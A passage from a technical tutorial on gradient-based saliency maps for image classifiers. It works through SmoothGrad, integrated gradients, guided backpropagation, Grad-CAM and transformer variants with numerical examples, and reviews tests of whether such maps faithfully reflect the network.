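For the four-pixel photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) with σ = 0.2, the first unit is on in about 96% of noisy copies and the second in about 86%. Averaged over many copies, the gradient is approximately (2.88, 2.88, −1.71, 1.71), compared with (3, 3, −2, 2) at the photograph. The second unit's contribution shrinks more because the photograph is closer to the point where that unit switches off.

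The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average score. A SmoothGrad map therefore shows how sensitive the score would be to each pixel if it were averaged over noisy copies of the image. When small-scale fluctuations in the gradient carry no information, this is probably more useful than the plain gradient. But it describes a neighbourhood of the photograph, whose size depends on the noise level.

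Some noisy copies are not valid images. In the example, the first pixel is 0.9, and noise with σ = 0.2 pushes it above the maximum of 1 in about 31% of copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad introduces. It measured proportions of up to 12.62% and proposes adapting the sampling to reduce them. Clipping the noisy values to the valid range is simpler, but it makes bright pixels darker on average and dark pixels brighter.

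*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the image, with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which does both. Adding noise to the weights produces a map averaged over many slightly different networks, none of which is exactly the network in use.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen photographs and found that SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than maps from plain gradients or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. They also compared maps for two objects in the same photograph, such as a cat and a dog, by rescaling the maps and subtracting one from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods.

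Smilkov and colleagues made all these judgements by eye. A map can look more coherent because it has lost meaningless variation or because it has lost real detail, and a viewer cannot tell which by looking. They also found that adding noise during training made maps clearer, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations has a similar effect on its gradients.

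Averaging does little about saturation. For f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.4 brings x below 1 in only about 0.6% of copies, so the averaged derivative is about 0.006. The calculation has to include values of x much further from 2 to show how x brought the output to 1.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients compares the photograph x with a second image x′, called the baseline, which is often completely black. To derive the method, move in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph and treat the score as a function of the fraction α of the distance covered:

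F(α) = S(x′ + α(x − x′))

By the chain rule, the slope of F is

dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∂S/∂x_i

with every derivative computed at the intermediate image x′ + α(x − x′). Integrating the left side from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(1) − F(0), which is S(x) − S(x′). Integrating each term on the right gives the attribution of one pixel:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i dα

The attributions of all the pixels therefore add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property known as completeness. The integral is the average derivative of S with respect to the pixel along the path, so each attribution is the change in the pixel multiplied by that average.

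The derivative of f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x) is 1 over the first half of the path from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the increase in the output.

For the four-pixel photograph and a black baseline, the intermediate images are α(0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2). The input to the first unit is 1.5α − 1, so this unit is on only when α is above 2/3. The average derivative of the first two pixels is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The input to the second unit is 0.3α, which is positive for every α above zero, so the average derivatives of the last two pixels stay at −2 and 2. The attributions are

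(0.9 × 1, 0.6 × 1, 0.5 × −2, 0.2 × 2) = (0.9, 0.6, −1.0, 0.4)

The integrated gradients values sum to 0.9, the photograph's score, because the black image has a score of 0. Gradient times input gave the first two pixels 2.7 and 1.8, leaving out the first unit's bias. Integrated gradients deducts the effect of this bias from the first two pixels' values, because the bias keeps the unit off for most of the path from the black image to the photograph.

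A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced images:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) Σ_k ∂S/∂x_i, at the images x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. Completeness provides a check, because the attributions should add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. With 20 steps, the attributions for the four-pixel photograph add up to 0.975 instead of 0.9, an error of about 8%. With 100 steps, they add up to 0.93. If the error is too large, more steps are needed.

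The images on the path from black to the photograph are dimmed copies of it. Integrated gradients therefore depends on how the network responds to dim images, which may be rare in its training data. In the four-pixel example, the first unit is off for two-thirds of the path, although it is on for the photograph itself.

Other paths between the same two images also satisfy completeness but can give different attributions. Suppose the score is the smaller of two pixel values, the baseline is (0, 0) and the image is (1, 3). On the straight path, the first pixel is always the smaller, so it receives the whole score of 1. If the pixels change one at a time instead, the score stays at 0 until the second change raises it to 1, so the pixel changed second receives the whole score. Averaging over both orders gives each pixel 0.5. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the preference between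 these two results somewhat subjective.

The same paper argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable pixels equally. Later researchers found counterexamples to its claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions under which the method is unique within a class of attribution methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity, symmetric monotonicity, and a rule that an input with no effect receives zero. These results are useful to someone who already accepts the conditions, but they do not show that the attributions match what a person wants to know about a photograph, and they do not determine which baseline to use.

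### Choosing a baseline

Attributions from integrated gradients explain why the photograph's score differs from the baseline's score. The choice of baseline can change them completely, as the four-pixel photograph illustrates:

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, all pixels 0 | 0 | (0.9, 0.6, −1.0, 0.4) | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey, all pixels 0.5 | 0 | (1.2, 0.3, 0, −0.6) | 0.9 |
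| White, all pixels 1 | 3 | (−0.3, −1.2, 1.0, −1.6) | −2.1 |

All three sets of attributions are complete. The fourth pixel's contribution changes sign between the black and mid-grey baselines, as it does with gradient times input. With the white baseline, the first two pixels count against the class because they are darker than white and darkening them lowers the score.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the photograph's output rather than to a difference between two outputs. This makes sense for a probability but less sense for a class score, because adding the same constant to every class score changes which baselines score zero without changing any probability. The black and grey baselines in the table also show that an output of exactly zero is not enough to decide which baseline to use.

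The paper gives another reason why a low output is not enough for a baseline. An adversarially perturbed photograph of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", but attributions relative to that image might reflect the perturbation. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal. Black images and images of pure noise both qualify, and the paper notes that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

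With a black baseline, as with gradient times input, black pixels receive no attribution. A black ball on a white background would be invisible in the map, however important it was to the classification.

The baseline also affects what a negative attribution means. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is never negative, so the attribution has the same sign as the average derivative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied the method with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The interiors of lesions received negative attributions and their edges positive ones, which the paper interprets as a sign that the network focuses on the boundary. The negative values mean that brightening the interior pixels from black lowered the output on average. They do not mean that the network would give a higher grade without the lesion, because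 removing it would leave healthy tissue rather than black pixels.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that the baseline should be an input of all zeros and that the network's output for this input should be the reference output. Object detectors show why the output needs its own reference. When Cui and Fan gave a black image to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, it still produced boxes and class scores. It would be extremely difficult to start instead from a desired output, such as a box at the origin, and find an image that produces it.

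They argue that a network processes an image on the basis of its pixel values, and that the natural reference for a pixel value is 0. But 0 can mean black, mid-grey or the average training image, depending on how the photograph is encoded.

Cui and Fan also propose judging attributions by how closely they add up to the output they are supposed to explain. This is a good test for calculation errors but too weak a test of faithfulness, because every row of the table would pass it. For a practical explanation, it may be better to choose a baseline that suits the question, and to repeat the calculation with at least one other baseline to see which attributions keep their sign.

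### Changing the backward rule at a ReLU

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce sharper maps by changing how derivatives pass backwards through a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus introduced DeconvNet to approximate the input of each layer from its output. Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet treats convolutional and max-pooling layers as ordinary backpropagation does and differs only at the ReLU.

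Let y be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and R the derivative that reaches its output in the backward pass. Plain backpropagation passes R on if y is positive. DeconvNet passes R on if R itself is positive, regardless of y. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced as a variant that works on a broader range of networks, requires both to be positive. The possible cases are:

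| Input y | Incoming derivative R | Plain backpropagation | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the four-pixel photograph, both units are on, and the incoming derivatives are 3 and −2. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both block the −2 and give (3, 3, 0, 0). The map no longer contains the evidence against the class. It also omits the fourth pixel, which has a derivative of 2. Brightening this pixel would raise the score by weakening the second unit, but both methods block the derivative through that unit because it counts against the class.

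*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of guided backpropagation and describes it as showing which pixels provide evidence for the presence of features that influence the output. In this variant, a pixel is prominent only if it connects to the output through active units and positive derivatives at every step, so the map has many more zeros than the true gradient. The map would not show when a network uses the absence of a feature as evidence, for example by lowering the score for "horse" when it detects stripes.

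Neither rule solves saturation. For f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU is off, so guided backpropagation gives zero. The incoming derivative is −1, so DeconvNet gives zero as well.

A more serious objection is that these maps may reproduce the photograph rather than explain the network's response to it. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class scores. All its weights were random, so it had learned nothing about images. They proved that with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class is chosen.

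A small patch of the image and each filter can be treated as vectors, with the filters pointing in random directions. The ReLU is on only for filters whose weighted sum is positive, and these all point at least slightly in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation also discards negative incoming derivatives, so it adds up these filters with positive weights only. The parts of the filters at right angles to the patch point in all directions and cancel out. The parts along the patch point the same way and accumulate, so the sum resembles the patch. Doing this for every overlapping patch redraws the image.

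Plain backpropagation keeps the negative incoming derivatives. In a random network these are as common as positive ones, so the parts along the patch cancel too. Nie and colleagues proved that the plain gradient map approaches random noise. DeconvNet also gives noise in this simple network, but adding max-pooling makes it behave much like guided backpropagation. The position of the largest value in a pooling window usually belongs to an active unit, so pooling indirectly gives DeconvNet information about which units the image activated.

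Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1 when each filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and three colours. Small filters require fewer than large ones, which is one reason convolutional networks produce crisp maps.

The proof assumes random weights, so it does not apply directly to trained networks. Trained filters cover only some directions, so patches that activate none of them disappear. This leaves a partial copy of the photograph with some of the background removed. Experiments on trained networks are consistent with the proof. Nie and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, using the scores of the top class and several randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient maps differed greatly between classes, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. Smilkov and colleagues likewise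 found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but was the worst at separating two objects in a photograph.

The same thing happens in the four-pixel network with a second class score of relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The plain gradients of the two scores are (3, 3, −2, 2) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Guided backpropagation gives (3, 3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which are identical after rescaling.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. For trained networks, this conclusion goes further than their proof, because the map still depends on which units are active. But a map that looks the same for every class cannot explain why the network chose one of them. Tests that randomise a network's weights give further reason for caution.

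### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by stopping the backward pass at a hidden convolutional layer, usually the last one. Let A^k be the activations of channel k, arranged in a grid of H rows and W columns. The steps are:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the activations A^k.
2. Backpropagate from the class score S_c to these activations.
3. Average each channel's derivatives over all positions to get one weight per channel:

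   α_k = (1/HW) Σ_uv ∂S_c/∂A^k_uv

4. Add up the channels with these weights and replace negative values with zero:

   L = relu(Σ_k α_k A^k)

5. Enlarge L to the size of the photograph, rescale it and lay it over the photograph.

Suppose the layer has a 2 × 2 grid and two channels. The first channel has an activation of 4 at the top left, 0 elsewhere, and a weight of 1. The second has activations of 2 in both bottom positions, 0 elsewhere, and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 4 at the top left, 0 at the top right and −2 in both bottom positions. After the ReLU, only the 4 remains. Like guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM removes evidence against the class, but it does so only once, after summing the contributions at each position, where positive and negative ones can cancel.

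The grid limits how much detail the map can show. If a network reduces a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to a 7 by 7 grid, each cell corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square, and the map cannot separate details within that square. The smooth edges of a typical Grad-CAM picture come from enlarging the map in the last step and add no information. The activation in a cell may also depend on a much larger area of the photograph than its square, because each convolution and pooling layer brings in information from neighbouring positions.

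Averaging the derivatives also loses information. If a channel has an activation of 2 at each of two positions, and the derivatives there are 1 and −1, the average is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel a weight of 0. LayerCAM, which Cui and Fan also examine, sets negative derivatives to zero and multiplies each activation by its own derivative, which gives 2 at the first position and 0 at the second. Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing when the derivatives are the same at every position, as they are when the network itself averages each channel before a final weighted sum.

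### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. It has no convolutional channels of the kind Grad-CAM uses. Cutting a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 tokens. Many of these networks add a classification token and compute the class scores from its final value. Within each block of layers, several attention heads mix information between the tokens. Skip connections add a layer's input back to its output.

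One can still compute the input gradient in the usual way, but to apply Grad-CAM one must choose what replaces the convolutional activations, such as the tokens at some point in a block, the outputs of the attention heads, or the attention weights. One must also choose a block, decide whether the derivatives come from the patch tokens or the classification token, and arrange the patch values back into a grid.

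Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined how researchers make and report these decisions. They screened about 550 papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a vision transformer. Of these, 101 cited only Grad-CAM or similar methods designed for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that did. They found 13 distinct adaptations among those 26.

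The decisions visibly change the map. For a single photograph of a terrier and one standard transformer, Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps. Some of the maps they computed highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like inverted versions of others. Maps from the last block were sometimes nearly blank. Only the classification token goes from that block to the classifier, so the final patch tokens don't affect the class scores and their derivatives are zero.

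The audit covers papers available from a few publishers and repositories, and it does not measure how many published maps are misleading. But it shows that "we used Grad-CAM" does not adequately describe a map from a vision transformer. A researcher with 100 candidate maps could pick the most convincing one, perhaps without intending to. Wall and colleagues advise researchers to report the exact quantity used, the block, the target, and how they treated the classification token, combined the heads, and converted the result back to a grid. Making these choices before looking at any maps would prevent much of the problem.

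Transformers also make contributions harder to account for. In a ReLU network, the contributions from the pixels and the biases add up exactly to the score. Attention, however, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. If an attention weight a multiplies a token value v, the output is av, but gradient times activation assigns av to the weight and another av to the value, for a total of 2av.

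*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes GradSkip, which corrects for several such features of transformers. It first rescales the gradients so that their overall size is the same in every layer. This reduces imbalances between layers, although one factor per layer cannot guarantee that contributions add up exactly. GradSkip then gives each token in the last layer a relevance proportional to the size of its activations multiplied by the size of their gradients, and passes the relevance back through the blocks.

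Many earlier methods treat all attention heads alike. GradSkip gives more weight to heads that carry more gradient and to heads that concentrate their attention on fewer tokens. It also estimates how much relevance should follow the attention and how much should follow the skip connection:

R^(l−1) = β WᵀR^l + (1 − β) R^l

R^l lists the relevance of each token at layer l, and W is the weighted attention matrix, whose rows each add up to 1. The fraction β compares two totals of gradient times activation, in absolute value, one using the block's output and the other its input. If the totals are 3 and 1, β is 3/4.

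For example, suppose all the relevance lies on the first of two tokens, so R^l = (1, 0). If 20% of this token's attention goes to itself and 80% to the second token, the attention route gives (0.2, 0.8), while the skip connection gives (1, 0). With β = 0.5, the result is (0.6, 0.4). Ignoring the skip connection would have moved most of the relevance to the second token.

Buratti and colleagues tested GradSkip on 5,000 ImageNet photographs by removing or restoring pixels in order of relevance and recording the network's output. With the ViT-Base network, GradSkip scored 0.44 to 0.45, depending on what replaced the removed pixels, and the next best method, MUTEX, scored 0.40 to 0.43. GradSkip required about 69 billion arithmetic operations per map, compared with about 1,000 billion for MUTEX and 141,000 billion for RISE, which runs the network on many randomly masked images.

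The saving in computation is more convincing than the improvement in scores. GradSkip ignores heads whose gradient flow is below 25% of the largest in the layer. Without this threshold, its score fell to 0.37, lower than MUTEX's. Buratti and colleagues examined thresholds on the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test photographs, so some of the small lead may come from tuning, although they tuned the competing methods too. GradSkip's relevances are never negative, so its maps do not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

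### Choosing a method

Gradient maps are not necessarily worse for taking less computation, but they do not directly measure what happens when part of a photograph is removed. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in favour of methods that mask regions, rerun the network and search for the regions that matter most. It describes such searches as the leading methods on tests that insert and delete regions. One approach repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 forward passes if every remaining region is tried at each step.

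Search methods have an advantage on these tests because they optimise almost the same quantity that the tests measure. They also have to replace masked regions with something, so the user must again choose a baseline. Gradients remain much more practical for a quick look at many photographs, and a search can then check the few cases that matter.

The table compares the gradient methods. All of them also require a choice of target.

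| Method | Cost per map | Resolution | Free choices | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Pixels | None besides the target | How would the score respond to a tiny change in each pixel? |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 forward and backward passes | Pixels | Noise level, number of copies | How would it respond on average across noisy copies of the photograph? |
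| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Pixels | Baseline, path, number of steps | How much of the difference from the baseline's score should each pixel receive? |
| DeconvNet | One forward and one backward pass | Pixels | None besides the target | Which pixels receive a signal if only positive signals pass back through each ReLU? |
| Guided backpropagation | One forward and one backward pass | Pixels | None besides the target | Which pixels affect the target through active units that support it? |
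| Grad-CAM | One forward and part of a backward pass | Grid of the chosen layer, such as 7 × 7 | Layer; many more in a transformer | Where are the channels active that tend to raise the score? |
| GradSkip | One forward and one backward pass, plus the relevance calculation | Grid of patches, such as 14 × 14 | Head threshold, balance between the two head measures | Which patches receive relevance through attention and skip connections? |

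## Testing whether a gradient map reflects the model

There is no known correct map to compare a gradient map with, so the available tests check for particular faults. Randomising the network's weights is a sensible first test because it takes little computation and can rule out a method straight away. Tests that remove the highlighted pixels come next, followed by tests on networks trained with a cue that the researcher planted.

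All of these tests need a control map made without the network. Common choices include random noise, a bright patch in the centre and the output of an edge detector. If a gradient map does no better than these controls, even a high score is not evidence of faithfulness.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the map each saliency method produced for a trained network with the one it produced for the same architecture with random weights. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't show what the network learned. An edge detector is the extreme case, because its output often resembles a gradient map but depends only on the photograph.

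Cascading randomisation replaces the weights of the output layer with random values, then those of the layer below as well, and so on down to the first layer. For Inception v3, this took 17 stages. Independent randomisation replaces the weights of one layer and leaves the others unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps were by rank correlation, with and without absolute values, and by SSIM, which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches.

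The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, even with every layer random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The result for guided backpropagation agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that, in a random network, the method approximately reproduces the photograph. The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did.

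With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values remained high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the input explains the difference. For the four-pixel photograph, gradient times input is (2.7, 1.8, −1.0, 0.4). Replacing the gradient (3, 3, −2, 2) with the unrelated values (−3, 2, 2, −2) gives (−2.7, 1.2, 1.0, −0.4). Both maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, so the rank correlation of their absolute values is 1, but it falls to −0.4 when the signs are kept. The test should therefore compare signed maps for methods whose signs are meaningful.

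Convolution alone can also make a map look sensible. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and an output that sums the ReLUs. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same around every pixel in a uniform area, so the derivatives there are equal, but both change at an edge. The edge therefore appears in the map whether or not the filter has been trained.

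In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed sign in places but kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. This test takes more computation than randomising the weights because it requires training a second network.

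### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map may stay the same after the network's weights are randomised and still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image from the MNIST dataset contains only a handwritten digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, and a correct map for either network would then highlight it. They argue that photographs with one centred object could have a similar effect.

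One way to test a gradient map is to design a task for which a trained network should use only part of the image. In one such task, each image contained two small photographs, one from each of two groups of classes, and the photograph from the first group determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached an accuracy of about 0.77. In an example where an espresso determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, they highlighted both photographs.

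Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. They give example maps without similarity scores, but the maps show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. They don't show that the method can explain why a network chose one class over another for the same photograph, which it failed to do in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

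Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test rewards noise. One of the two factors in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.04 and C is 0.0009. A covariance of 0.02 gives 0.51, whereas a covariance of zero gives 0.01. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM in absolute value. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore pass almost perfectly. Plain gradients may owe part of their good result to their speckle.

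Binder and colleagues also argue that even a faithful map should change only partly when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the score's derivative with respect to that pixel is zero whatever the upper layers do. They randomised the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth and computed maps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the inputs of each layer in turn. A lake surface and an area of grass received little relevance both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations around a randomised layer, and the class scores remained clearly correlated with those from before randomisation.

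These arguments are convincing reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But a map that stays the same when every layer is randomised still fails the test, because no trained lower layers remain to account for the similarity.

Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of photographs and compared the resulting changes in the network's output with each map. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP matched these changes substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This may be because a map that partly copies the photograph can still highlight the object, where the important pixels often are. Highlighting influential pixels is a separate property from depending on the weights, so a method needs to pass a removal test as well.

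### Removing the highlighted pixels

The oldest removal test for convolutional networks produces its own map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face lowered the probability sharply, and with the face covered but a ball still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel of the last convolutional layer responded to text, but covering a wheel affected the classification most. A gradient map for that channel would therefore have explained the class poorly.

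Deletion and insertion tests score an existing map by changing the image in steps and recording the class probability after each one. Deletion removes pixels or patches from the photograph, starting with those the map ranks highest. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly and the area large.

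Removing pixels means replacing them with other values, and the choice of values can completely change the result. The four-pixel network gives the photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.9. The table shows the score after replacing one pixel.

| Pixel replaced | With black (0) | With mid-grey (0.5) | With white (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| x₂ | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| x₃ | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
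| x₄ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When removed pixels are replaced with black, the first two pixels matter most to the score. When they are replaced with white, removing either of the first two raises the score, and only removing the third lowers it. A different map would therefore do best on a deletion test with each colour.

A photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything in a large network's training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the squares hide evidence. Squares placed using a random map also make the image strange, so a random map is an essential control.

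Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement matters for a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5%, either by replacing them with fixed intensities or by attention masking, which leaves the intensities unchanged and excludes the patches from the transformer's attention calculations.

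The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention across layers and weights it by gradients. HiResCAM resembles Grad-CAM but multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of by an average derivative.

| Map | Black | Scan's minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
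| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map beat the random one by only 0.009, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. The black value was outside the intensity range of the test scans, so it probably disrupted the network regardless of where the patches were. With attention masking instead, the best maps beat the random one by 0.176, and HiResCAM was clearly better than random.

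Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker for the two best methods, because their scores are very close and their confidence intervals overlap. The change in their lead over the random map is much larger. The network's accuracy was only 0.57, and the study did not include pixel-gradient maps, so its ranking may not apply to them.

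Attention masking is more principled than painting patches black, but it works only for transformers. A transformer trained on complete images may still behave unusually when tokens are missing. For a convolutional network, it is better to repeat the test with at least two replacements, such as a blurred copy and the average colour, and report the random map's score for each.

### Retraining after removal

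*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on such images, a fall in accuracy is less likely to come from their unfamiliarity and is better evidence that the removed pixels contained useful information. The paper reports that several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings in this test.

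However, the new network may use different evidence from the old one. If the original network recognises horses only by a watermark, a faithful map highlights the watermark, which is then removed. A new network can then learn to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map fails the test.

The mask can also reveal the class. If the map outlines each object, the removed area has the object's shape, which the new network can learn to recognise. ROAR is therefore better at measuring which pixels contain information about the class than at explaining a particular network. It also takes a lot of computation, because each method and each amount of removal requires more training.

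### A random control on detectors of AI-generated images

Whether a map beats a random one can depend on the network as well as the method. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built detectors of AI-generated images for photographs in marketplace reviews, where a marketplace might need a map to justify rejecting a photograph. They blurred regions in the order given by each map and measured the average fall in the detector's raw score. A map passed if this fall was larger than for a random map and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

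With the final detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on 200 photographs with AI-edited regions, and 8 did so on 60 fully generated images. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients beat the random map on both sets. On the edited photographs, their advantages over it were 0.128 and 0.119 respectively, compared with about 0.18 for the best methods, which mask parts of the image. None of the Grad-CAM variants beat the random map on either set.

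An earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its maps beat the random map on edited photographs. When the output hardly responds to an image, there is little for a map to explain, so the size of the response is worth checking before comparing methods.

The maps that did well in the removal test often did poorly at locating the edited region. Kuturin and colleagues measured average precision, which is higher when pixels in the edited region rank above the others. SmoothGrad scored 0.197, barely above the random map's 0.170, while a map with a bright patch in the centre scored 0.462 because many of the edits were near the centre. In the removal test, however, removing the centre of the photograph was not demonstrably better than removing random regions.

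Kuturin and colleagues do not claim to have found a faithful explanation. They write that beating the random map is necessary but not sufficient, and that failing to beat it doesn't prove a map is uninformative. All these results also depend on blurring. For the earlier detector, replacing regions with the average colour instead of blurring them reversed the sign of the advantage for a family of region-based methods.

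In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain MRI tumour classifier to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image is flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27% with ordinary training. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 for both networks. The maps agreed better with the radiologists' outlines, but there was no consistent sign that they better reflected what influenced the network's output.

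How well a map matches a human outline also depends on the cut-off applied to the map. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of masking regions, ranked fourth with a cut-off of 0.3 and first with a cut-off of 0.7. Averaging over many cut-offs avoids this problem, but the result still measures agreement with the outline.

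### Networks with planted cues

Researchers can come closer to having a correct answer to check a map against by designing the images themselves. Each image in Shah and colleagues' BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block, which is the top one in some images and the bottom one in others, contains a digit that determines the label. The other contains an uninformative pattern. A map of the evidence in a particular image should highlight only the block with the digit.

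The input gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted the other block too. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image shows where informative features appear in other images. They proved that it occurs on a simplified version of the dataset for networks with one very wide hidden layer.

A linear score is enough to see how leakage can arise. Let t be the pixels of the top block and b those of the bottom block, and suppose the network applies the same weights w to both:

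S = w · t + w · b

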